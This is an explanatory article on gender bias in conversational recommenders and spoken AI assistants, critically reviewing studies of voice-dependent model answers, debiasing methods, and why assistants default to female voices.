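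None of this involves gender, but popularity may be connected to it. A film counts as popular if many people in the data mention it. If men wrote most of ReDial, films that men like would count as popular, and a system that favours popular films would give worse suggestions to a woman with different tastes. A popularity score would not reveal this. More obscure films might not suit her better either, as many of those may also appeal mainly to men.

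Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant experiment but object that such studies did not use real conversations in which one person recommends something to another. They did not run such a study with real conversations themselves, and no published study appears to have compared a ReDial-trained system's suggestions for women and men. Moradi and Farnadi call for research into whether conversational systems reduce or worsen gender bias.

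Part of the missing test would be easy to run, even without knowing the workers' gender. Someone could add "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to the seeker's opening message in the 1,342 test conversations and compare the films that a system suggests. They would also need to try an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm at home", to see how much any change in wording alters the list. The original system's suggestions should barely change, because its ranking depends on the films mentioned. KGSF also uses the words of the conversation, so it could respond to the added sentence.

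This would show whether suggestions change with gender, but not whether they suit women and men equally well.

### Personalisation or stereotype?

A recommender is supposed to suggest different things to different people, so a difference between women and men is not necessarily unfair. Suppose half the users are women, 60% of men and 30% of women prefer action films, and everyone else prefers dramas. Suggesting action films to everyone would satisfy 45% of users, and suggesting dramas to everyone would satisfy 55%. Suggesting action films to men and dramas to women would satisfy 65%.

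The best argument for using gender is that a stereotype that is true on average can make suggestions better on average, though it makes them worse for women who like action films and men who don't. But an assistant can also ask "action or drama?", which would satisfy nearly everyone in the example. Asking takes a few seconds in a conversation, so guessing is harder to justify there than on a website that has to fill its front page before the visitor has done anything.

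Stereotypes about which films women and men like seem to have some basis. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, surveyed 630 people about which genres they associate with each gender, and cite earlier research in which such beliefs were right about which gender liked a genre more. A model could still exaggerate the difference. Andre and colleagues did not compare the 41% and 15% in their test with what boys and girls actually watch. MovieLens 1M would allow a rough comparison for men and women, since it records both gender and ratings.

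A recommender that uses only people's ratings, and not their gender, will still suggest somewhat different films to women and men on average, because tastes carry information about gender. According to Roy and colleagues, earlier researchers could infer people's gender from their film ratings with about 80% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, since guessing "man" every time would be right for 72% of MovieLens 1M users. The difference in suggestions is easier to defend when it follows from what each person has said they like.

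Researchers disagree about which differences count as bias. Andre and colleagues count any departure from the neutral list, though they concede that a model with a perfect score might not be personalising at all. They ask whether suggesting Italian films to an Italian speaker is bias or good service. Prabhune and colleagues count a difference as bias only where the answer should not depend on gender, and admit that this judgement is subjective.

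Shen and colleagues object to recommendations that change because of details unrelated to preference, such as a friend's name. This is the most useful definition of bias for an assistant, because it still lets the assistant act on stated tastes. Some cases remain hard to judge. A gay couple may be glad to see a gay bar among the suggestions, or may find it intrusive that the system drew a conclusion from one word. In the 2022 version of their paper, Shen and colleagues ask when such inference has gone "too far" but don't answer the question. In the later version, they also leave open whether offering women desserts harms them.

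The answer probably depends on what the assistant is recommending. An unwanted romantic comedy wastes an evening at most, whereas a list of degrees or jobs can affect someone's income for years. Andre and colleagues also worry about a vicious circle in which a system suggests romantic films to women, the women watch some, and the system treats this as proof that women want more.

Users can break the feedback loop by objecting to recommendations, but only if they notice a problem. A woman who gets three action films in a list of 20 has no way of knowing that a man would have got eight.

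## Does a spoken assistant answer differently when it hears a woman or a man?

Some spoken assistants answer women and men differently. In tests with identical wording, many models that accept audio suggest different hobbies and products to women and men and describe them with different adjectives. Gender differences in yes-or-no decisions are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation, and some models show none on particular tests.

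### How the sound of a voice can affect an answer

A model that takes in audio first uses an encoder to convert the recording into lists of numbers. A language model then generates the answer from these numbers and any written instructions. The numbers reflect pitch and tone as well as words, so they differ when a woman and a man say the same sentence. If the model has learned to associate higher voices with certain words or topics, a higher voice makes those more likely to appear in its answer.

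If a system transcribes the request before answering, its language model doesn't receive the sound of the speaker's voice. The answer can still depend on words such as "my husband" and on recognition errors that affect one speaker more than another.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how transcribing speech first affects a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B answered spoken multiple-choice questions either straight from the audio or after transcribing it. Their answers to a male and a female synthetic voice agreed more often when the models transcribed the audio first.

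Gender had little effect in this study even without a transcript. On questions in American English, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 82% right with the male voice and 80% with the female one. The largest gap was four points, in Beijing Mandarin, in favour of the female voice. Reversing the order of the answer options made a bigger difference. *When Voice Matters* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) found that option order also affects multiple-choice tests of gender bias. However, quiz questions have one right answer, so there is little room for stereotypes to affect the responses.

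### Job interviews and awards in FairDialogue

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, tested requests with more room for judgement. Their dataset, FairDialogue, has about 7,200 synthetic recordings. In some, the speaker asks for a decision about a job interview, a task assignment or an award, and in others for a recommendation for a career, a course or entertainment.

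GPT-4o wrote the requests. A job applicant, for example, names the position, describes relevant experience, admits to a limitation or two and asks for a clear answer. The researchers kept gender, age and accent out of the text. One speech synthesiser then read the requests in male and female, young and elderly voices, and another read them in five accents.

They played the recordings to two commercial models, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice. (The paper's description of the set-up names a smaller Gemini model, Flash Lite, so it is unclear which version they used.)

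For decisions, they calculated a group unfairness score. With two genders, it comes down to this:

score = (1/N) × Σ |P(yes, woman's voice) − P(yes, man's voice)|

The sum covers all N requests, and P is the probability that the model answers yes. Suppose a model answers 100 requests once in each voice, and its answer changes with the voice for 11 of them. Each of those 11 adds 1 to the sum and the others add 0, so the score is 11/100 = 0.11, which is about what Gemini scored.

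| | Awards | Interviews | Task assignments | Gender average | Accent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.129 | 0.089 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.147 | 0.205 | 0.164 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.143 |

These scores measure the size of each difference but not its direction, so they do not show whether the models disadvantaged women. A model scores 0.11 whether men get all 11 extra yeses or men get six and women five. Wu and colleagues do not report which gender got more.

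The scores may also include variation unrelated to gender. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but they report no repeat runs, no significance tests and no comparison between two voices of the same gender. Many of the requests were deliberately borderline, so a trivial difference in the sound might change the answer. Random variation alone could produce Gemini's score. If a model answered yes at random 94% of the time, whatever the voice, two answers to the same request would differ in 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11% of cases.

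The accent scores offer a check, because changing the accent also changes the voice. If any change of voice were enough to change a model's decision, accent should score about as high as gender, and for Gemini it nearly does. Qwen2.5-Omni's gender score is more than three times its accent score, and GPT-4o Audio's is about twice, so those two models probably did respond to something that differed between the male and female voices. The check is only rough because a different synthesiser made the accent recordings.

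Synthetic speech keeps the words and recording conditions the same, which is hard to do with real people. But the paper does not report how many voices represented each gender. If there were only one or two, a rough or hurried male voice could produce what looks like a gender effect.

Wu and colleagues conclude that commercial models are generally less biased. Gemini's decision scores fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o Audio has an average close to Qwen2.5-Omni's and a worse score on awards.

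### Recommendation scores that do not fit their formula

For recommendations, the researchers listed the top ten keywords for each group and measured how well the rankings agreed. They then reported the range, which is the highest agreement between any two groups minus the lowest. With two gender groups there is only one pair, so the highest and lowest agreement are the same and the range is always zero.

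The published gender ranges are 0.505 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.506 for GPT-4o Audio, 0.639 for Gemini and 0.666 for GLM-4-Voice, all far from zero. The printed formula could not produce these values for any number of groups. It counts the pairs of items that two lists rank in the same order and, for ten-item lists, divides by 10 × 11 = 110. Ten items form only 45 pairs, so two identical lists score 0.41. The maximum rises for longer lists but never reaches 0.5.

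Wu and colleagues must therefore have calculated something other than what they describe. They have released their code and data, so someone could find out what they calculated. Until then, readers can learn little from the figures about how differently the models advised women and men.

The paper's text also gives the higher ranges to GPT-4o Audio and the lower ones to Gemini, but its results table shows the reverse. If the table is right, Gemini had the lowest unfairness score for decisions but nearly the highest range for recommendations, which weakens the claim that commercial models are fairer.

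### Arguing with a refusal

Wu's team also tested whether a model would reverse a refusal. They took requests that the models had refused for every group and objected to the refusal for up to four more turns. They report results only for the two downloadable models.

GLM-4-Voice reversed its decision for 91% of the young men and 84% of the young women, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 71% and 69%. Elderly men did best with both models, at 95% and 88%. The paper does not report results for elderly women or the number of conversations. If each group had 100 conversations, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

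The researchers suggest that training data may explain the differences, because it contains social biases or too few examples of some groups. They did not test this by training a model on different data.

### Surgery recommendations

Unlike FairDialogue, *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) compared audio with text. Tam and Chen gave six models 170 medical cases and asked whether the patient needed surgery. Each case came as text, as a recording and as an automatic transcript of the recording. The recordings used 36 synthetic voice profiles. Twelve copied volunteers, balanced by age and gender, and the other 24 copied four more speakers in six styles each, such as sad or whispering.

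Recommendations often changed sharply between text and audio. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 26.5% of cases from text and 5.3% from audio, while DeSTA2.5, an open model, went from 53.9% to 88.8%. Tam and Chen attribute such shifts largely to vocal cues, but small errors in the wording may also explain them. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases from the original text, 75.3% from audio and only 14.8% from the transcripts, which contained no vocal cues and got only about 6% of the words wrong. If small errors in the text can change decisions that much, the gap between text and audio isn't good evidence of a reaction to the voice.

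Comparing women's voices with men's is more informative, because both are audio. The table shows how often each model recommended surgery when it answered directly and when it first reasoned about the likely disease.

| | Direct: men | Direct: women | With reasoning: men | With reasoning: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
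| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 76.7% | 73.2% | 30.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 14.3% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 93.5% | 83.7% | 20.9% | 18.9% |

When the models answered directly, Tam and Chen found significant gender gaps in half of them. DeSTA2.5 had the largest gap, which is ten points in the paper's table but eight in its text. When the models reasoned before answering, no gap exceeded two points and none was significant. Wei's team likewise found that step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash's quiz answers more consistent between the male and female voices.

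Age had a stronger and more persistent effect. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B recommended surgery for 85.3% of young voices and 73.5% of old ones. With reasoning, five of the six models still showed significant age gaps. A patient's age may be relevant to a decision about surgery, but the case notes are a better source for it than the voice.

Even the statistically significant results are based on few people. The test treated each recommendation as independent evidence, although hundreds of them came from the same few voices.

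### Hobbies for real voices

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using recordings of real people. The 48 male and 43 female actors spoke the same 12 neutral sentences. Twelve models then suggested three hobbies for each speaker, wrote a story, guessed what the speaker would buy, cast them in a television show or reviewed them as a job candidate.

For two genders, the researchers' score works out as:

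score = 100 × ½ × Σ |share of women's results − share of men's results|

If cooking made up 30% of hobby suggestions for women and 10% for men, hiking made up 10% for women and 30% for men, and all other hobbies were suggested equally often to both, the score would be 100 × ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored roughly that. The 12 models averaged 14 for hobbies, 12 for stories, 11 for shopping, 6 for casting and 2 for job reviews.

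Lin and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the scores by randomly reassigning the speakers to two groups 10,000 times. They kept each speaker's recordings together so that one unusual voice could not count as hundreds of independent results. All 12 models showed a statistically significant difference in the hobbies they suggested. This is the best evidence that audio models make different suggestions to women and men.

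DeSTA2.5 had by far the highest hobby score, at 46. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means that 54% of the two groups' suggestions overlap, although they write that the suggestions barely overlap.

The hobby prompt encouraged the models to use the voice by telling them to rely on the "implicit context from the audio". The sentences themselves had nothing to do with hobbies, so the models had little besides the voice to base an answer on, just as models in some text-based tests were given only the user's gender.

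Job reviews differed far less by gender, and seven models showed no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily mean they were fair, since most models rated nearly everyone as a mid-level candidate who deserved average pay.

### Pitch and stereotypes

*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them choose between two terms to describe a speaker, such as "logical" and "emotional" or "lawyer" and "legal assistant". The 1,370 recordings, some real and some synthetic, paired each male speaker with a female speaker who said the same thing.

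Gemini 2.5 Pro followed gender stereotypes most closely. The odds that it chose the more male-dominated job were 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. When it received the same words as text, with a typically male or female name in front, the ratio was about 1.3. Most of the other models also stereotyped more from voices than from names, though GPT-4o Audio did not.

Holtermann and colleagues then lowered the pitch of the highest-pitched eighth of the recordings to match the lowest eighth. After this change, the models' choices of adjective for the two sets no longer differed significantly. Since the words and speakers stayed the same, this is good evidence that pitch causes much of the difference.

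Three models, Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2, showed no significant bias. Two of them were also poor at telling women's voices from men's. Llama-Omni was right 36% of the time and Voxtral 54%, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that the ability to detect gender drives the stereotyping. That fits the results, but a model that shows no significant bias on one task may still show it on another. A small version of Voxtral showed significant gender differences on all five of Lin's tasks.

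A model that is good at recognising gender may still judge by the topic rather than the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read passages on stereotypically masculine or feminine topics and asked five models for the speaker's gender. When the topic clashed with an English voice, OpenAI's model was wrong every time, for example labelling a male voice as female when it talked about nurseries. Across all three languages, it was wrong 90% of the time when topic and voice clashed and 2% of the time when they matched. Kimi-Audio, however, made no mistakes in English or Spanish. An assistant that guesses gender from the topic could misjudge a man who asks for a romantic comedy, whatever his voice sounds like.

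### Helpfulness and newer models

Besides making stereotyped suggestions, a spoken assistant may give some speakers less useful answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) had another model rate 2,880 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Whether women or men got more helpful answers depended on the accent. Women with Eastern European accents got the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15, compared with about 3.5 for men with the same accent. Women with American or southern British accents got slightly more helpful answers than men with those accents. But only one woman and one man represented each accent, so the differences could come from individual voices.

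Few tests cover the voice models released in 2026. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-realtime-2 and two versions of Gemini 3.1. Volunteers recorded dangerous requests and stereotypes, such as the claim that women are less logical than men, and the researchers checked whether the models went along with them. Harmful answers were about twice as common in French, German, Italian and Spanish (10.0%) as in English (5.1%). The published recordings contain 26 voices, too few to compare women and men reliably within each language.

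Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, designed a test that takes account of ordinary variation. They measure how much a model's responses differ between two voices that say the same thing, then subtract how much the responses differ when the same voice repeats it:

effect of the voice = difference between two voices − difference between repeats

A model that ignores the voice should score about zero. The voice reportedly did matter in two commercial models, but the 24 synthetic voices also varied in age and accent, so that overall result does not establish a gender gap. Applying the same subtraction to FairDialogue would show how much of Gemini's 0.112 is related to gender.

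### Making a model ignore the speaker's gender

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that it would behave the same with all of them, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The model's accuracy on four sets of questions was marginally lower with 27 varied voices than with OpenAI's own synthetic ones, but the difference was not significant. The comparison did not separate gender from accent and used questions with known answers, so it does not conflict with the gender differences that others found in GPT-4o's decisions.

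Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, removed the information about gender instead. They attached a small classifier to identify the speaker's gender from the encoder's output, and trained the encoder to make the classifier fail. At the same time, they trained the model on ordinary audio tasks to preserve its other abilities.

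They then repeated Holtermann's word-choice test on three models. The table gives the odds ratio, where 1 means no stereotyping.

| | Original model | Gender removed | Gender detection restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Stereotyping fell in all three, which supports the idea that gender information in the encoder causes part of it. However, the comparison models had no extra training, so the training itself may account for some of the drop.

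Removing the information had side effects. Two of the models used the wrong pronoun for speakers more often. Qwen3-Omni, when asked for a speaker's gender, answered "female" 95.5% of the time. Two models also lost up to four points on a general test of audio understanding. Setting every voice to the same pitch, the simpler remedy, lowered all three models' scores by four to six points, and Qwen3-Omni still identified the speaker's gender 66% of the time.

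The last column of the table shows an attempted compromise, in which the model can still recognise gender but should ignore it unless asked about it. Al Ali and colleagues trained each original model to imitate its gender-unaware version on questions where gender should not matter. Qwen3-Omni recovered its near-perfect gender detection, but nearly all of its original stereotyping also returned.

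## Why do voice assistants so often sound female?

Voice assistants often sound female mainly because their makers chose female voices, usually saying that users prefer them. Google has also said that speech synthesis worked better with women's voices when it built its Assistant. Later accounts attributed this to training data with more speech from women, whereas the usual complaint about speech recognition is that the data often has less. The training data explanation may be partly true, but there is little evidence for it.

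### What Google said

Google's Assistant launched in 2016 with a single female voice. In 2019 Brant Ward, a product manager for the Assistant, said in an interview that Google had wanted a male voice from the start (Business Insider, *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants like Siri*). Ward said the guidance at the time was that the technology "performed better for a female voice", because early systems had become "tuned to female voices". The higher pitch of women's voices reportedly made them easier to understand on systems with a limited frequency range. In the quoted remarks, Ward does not mention how many recordings of women and men anyone had.

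Later accounts cite the training data as a reason. Glover (2022), in *Hey Siri, Do AI Voice Assistants Reinforce Gender Bias?*, writes that Google blamed systems "trained primarily on feminine voices". *Gender Bias in AI*, an article by the marketing agency Adapt Worldwide, attributes a fuller explanation to Ward. In this account, the software that marked where each sound starts and ends in a recording was less accurate for men, and a male voice would have taken over a year to build. The agency gives no source, so this is weaker evidence than the interview, but the mechanism is plausible.

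### How a synthesiser could depend on women's voices

*WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017) explains that most synthesisers of the time made new sentences by joining tiny pieces of speech, cut by software from an actor's many hours of studio recordings. To say "film", for example, a system might take the "f" from one sentence and the rest from another. If the software that cut the recordings had learned mostly from women's speech, it would cut a man's recordings less accurately. A piece meant to contain only the "f" might include the start of the vowel, and the joined-up speech would sound rough.

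On this account, the tools that engineers use for every voice handle male recordings less well than female ones, so hiring a male actor would not remove the skew.

Glover and Adapt Worldwide also trace the surplus of female recordings to telephone operators, who were nearly all women by the end of the 1880s. This is hard to believe, because a synthetic voice made by joining pieces of recorded speech needs many hours of high-quality recordings from one person, and old telephone calls do not provide that.

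Speech synthesis has not always favoured female voices either. According to Gendered Innovations, early speech aids for disabled people had male voices by default, and the Votrax Type'N'Talk could not produce a female pitch. The engineer Dennis Klatt described a young woman, injured in a car crash, who refused to use a talking aid because it made her sound masculine. These devices are older than the systems Ward described, so both accounts could be correct.

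### What changed with WaveNet

In October 2017 Google replaced the joined-up recordings with WaveNet, a neural network from its sister company DeepMind. WaveNet generates the sound wave point by point, with 24,000 points for each second of audio, and bases each point on the ones before it. It can also train on several people's voices at once. It learns from each speaker how sounds follow each other and applies this to the others, so it needs fewer recordings of the target voice.

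Van den Oord and Walters published the number of hours of recordings used for each voice and listeners' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how natural it sounded. They call the two main American voices I and II, and Android Police (2017) identified Voice II as the new male one.

| | Hours of recordings | Best older method | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice I (female) | 65 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Voice II (male) | 21 | 4.09 | 4.31 |

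Google had three times as much speech for its female voice as for its male one. That fits the claim about data, but Google may have recorded more of the female voice because it had already been in use for a year. The male voice scored only 0.1 points lower with the older method and 0.03 points lower with WaveNet. If the older method's gap was that small in 2016, it was a weak reason to launch without a male voice, though Google may have improved the male voice in the meantime.

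New voices then became much faster to produce. Google added six in May 2018, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that work which once took hundreds of hours in a studio now took a few weeks (Android Police, 2018). Developers still sometimes started with a woman's voice. Google's research system Tacotron 2 could imitate only one female speaker and needed retraining to sound like a man, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google has created an AI that sounds indistinguishable from humans* (2018).

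By 2022 the technical reason for using female voices had largely gone. Matthew Aylett of CereProc, a speech synthesis company, told Glover that a masculine assistant was generally as easy to make as a feminine one. Non-binary voices were harder to make. Many voice databases sort all their speakers into feminine and masculine, so CereProc and the consultancy Accenture had to collect recordings from non-binary and transgender people to build a non-binary voice called Sam.

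### Users' preferences and women's work

Daniel Rausch, the head of Amazon's smart-home division, told Business Insider that Alexa has a woman's voice because the company's research found one to be more "sympathetic" and better received. *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) reports that Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant. Neither statement includes figures.

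Other evidence suggests that the preference is real but not very strong. The industry site Voicebot found a measurable preference for female synthetic voices in *Voice Preference by Sex of the Evaluator* (2019), but called it "not overwhelming" and advised companies to pick whichever voice suited their product. In a 2020 survey that Blakemore describes, most women and most men wanted a female voice on a smart speaker. But Ward wrote in *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* (2019) that people do not always keep their current voice after trying another.

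The preference may come from ideas about women's work. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* cites research showing that Americans associate helpfulness with women and authority with men. In 2016 the media agency Maxus found that personal assistant bots were almost all female, while bots for fields such as law and finance were almost all male, according to Brookings' *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem*. A technical problem with male voices would not produce that pattern, nor would it explain why Amazon and Microsoft gave their assistants women's names, since a name requires no recordings.

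Still, the preference for female voices extends beyond clerical tasks. Blakemore describes a study, co-authored by the psychologist Chris Mayhorn, in which participants trusted a female voice more for advice about medication.

UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, offered another explanation in 2019, blaming the near-absence of women from the technical teams. Such teams may be less likely to question a female default, but this does not explain why one company would choose different defaults for different countries. Siri had a male voice by default in Arabic, Dutch, French and British English, according to UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018). Apple could evidently make male voices good enough to be defaults, so its female default in the United States looks like a choice for that market.

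### Default voices since 2020

Companies have moved away from female defaults, some more than others. The table gives the date of each description, because defaults can change with any update. The entry for Gemini, the chatbot Google introduced after the Assistant, comes from Android Authority's *Google Gemini tries out a second voice* (2024).

| Assistant | Default voice | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
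| Siri, all languages | Female in about 27 of the 34 languages with both options | 2020 | Brookings |
| Siri, American English | No longer female by default | 2021 | Glover |
| Google Assistant on Nest speakers | Female-sounding or male-sounding, at random | 2021 | Google |
| Alexa | Female, with a male-sounding option called Ziggy | 2022 | Glover |
| Gemini | A single voice, which changed from male to female | July 2024 | Android Authority |

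These descriptions are all too old to establish the default in late 2026. Gemini, for example, later got ten voices, and Google recorded a variety of actors for them, according to Fast Company Middle East. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* lists the newer voices that Google sells to other developers, and about half of them are male.

Some companies have also removed gender from their voice labels. Google first called its voices "Voice I" and "Voice II" and later named them after colours. Beth Tsai, who led policy for Google Assistant, tells Reeve in *Creating an inclusive virtual voice assistant* that Google wanted to challenge the idea that assistants must be women. When Brookings asked Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant about their gender in 2020, none claimed to have one.

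Labelling a voice neutral or denying that it has a gender probably makes little difference to what people hear. In a 2021 study that Blakemore describes, participants booked a flight or answered a financial survey with the help of voices of different pitches. They consistently assigned a gender even to a neutral voice, although they could answer that they were undecided. In *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues object that some companies deny their assistants are gendered while designing them in ways that suggest otherwise.

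### Replies that staff wrote

UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* takes its title from a reply Siri gave to users who called it a "bitch". It criticised assistants for presenting women as "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers", even in response to abuse.

Training data had little to do with such replies. *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, a paper about assistants' personalities, calls this a bias "not learnt from data, but encoded during the design process". When Leah Fessler of the news site Quartz tested four assistants in 2017, Siri could answer both "you're a bitch" and "you're a slut" with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa thanked the user for the feedback both times. The identical answers to different insults suggest that someone wrote them in advance. By contrast, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users. Microsoft released it in 2016 to improve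 through small talk, and within 24 hours it was producing sexist and racist messages, according to Gendered Innovations.

Staff had written the lines and could replace them without retraining anything. Brookings repeated Fessler's test in July 2020. The table shows the assistants' replies to "you're a bitch" (Siri had several in 2017).

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" | "I won't respond to that" |
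| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

Replies to compliments on the assistant's looks changed less. In both years, Alexa and Google Assistant thanked users who told them "you're pretty". By 2020, Google Assistant was objecting to insults and Siri answered "No" to a request for sex, so Gendered Innovations is too sweeping when it objects that the updated assistants still deflect abuse and never say "no" or call it inappropriate.

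UNESCO's larger concern is that obedient female assistants teach people to expect obedience from women. The evidence for this is weaker. In the study with voices of different pitches, participants described female voices as "delicate" and "empathetic" and male ones as "dominant". People evidently apply gender stereotypes to voice assistants, but the experiment did not test whether using an assistant changes how they treat women.

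Data and design are harder to separate in assistants that use a language model to write their replies. Staff influence those replies through example answers and ratings, but patterns in the model's training text also shape them.

### A speech generator that picks its own speaker

A company chooses its assistant's default voice, but Bark, a speech generator from Suno, picks a speaker itself if the user does not specify one, so its choices can reveal more about what a model has learned. *Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) tested whether those choices follow gender stereotypes.

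The researchers wrote 26 short texts in the first person, each about a different job held mostly by men or mostly by women, according to American employment figures. One example is "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". Another 60 texts each put a word that people associate with men or women, such as "provider" or "tutu", into the same pair of sentences. To check whether Bark responds to gender at all, they also added names to the job texts ("My name is David"). Bark read every text ten times. A classifier then labelled each voice as female or male, and the researchers listened to recordings to check its labels.

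| Type of text | Female voices when the text suggests a woman | Female voices when the text suggests a man |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 80% | 11% |
| Jobs | 60% | 62% |
| Gendered words | 66% | 50% |

Bark clearly tends to use a voice whose gender matches the name in the text. It can learn this from recorded speech, where nearly everyone who says "my name is David" is a man. But it used female voices equally often for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs.

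The gendered words fall in between, with a statistically significant difference. Puhach and colleagues conclude that Bark has no strong systematic bias, since half of the words produced a mixture of voices. Some of the difference is reasonable, because "housewife" and "guy" indicate a gender.

They are more concerned about words such as "fussy", "prissy" and "seashell", which got a female voice at least 70% of the time in two separate runs. Eight of the 60 words met this threshold, but chance could account for most of them. Bark used female voices for about 58% of these texts overall. If it had chosen voices at random at that rate, about six words would have met the threshold, assuming ten readings per run. Six jobs also consistently got a female voice, including "CEO" and "analyst" as well as "librarian", but this result is doubtful too because chance would produce about four. The consistently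 male results, "mechanic", "guy" and "macho", are much harder to explain by chance.

Bark's neutral rate of female voices is also unclear. For most of ten neutral texts, such as summaries of Wikipedia articles, it used a female voice no more than 30% of the time. But the researchers' statistical model estimated the neutral rate at 46%, and Bark read the job texts in a female voice about 60% of the time. Something about these first-person texts other than the jobs may have made a female voice more likely.

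In a further test, the researchers gave Bark a sample voice whose gender might not match the name in the text. Bark first converts text into a rough code for speech and then turns the code into sound. When the sample voice influenced only the later steps, a female name raised the estimated chance of a female voice by 11 percentage points. When it also influenced the first step, the name's effect was about half as large. This suggests that Bark picks up gender from the text while producing the code.

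Probably nobody at Suno decided that mechanics should sound male, so Bark likely learned the association from its training recordings. The voices Bark produces are therefore more direct evidence of learned associations than Alexa's default voice is. But Puhach and colleagues did not examine the training recordings, and they note that the model's design could also be responsible. Nine of the ten ready-made English voices Suno supplies with Bark are male, whereas most assistants lean female.
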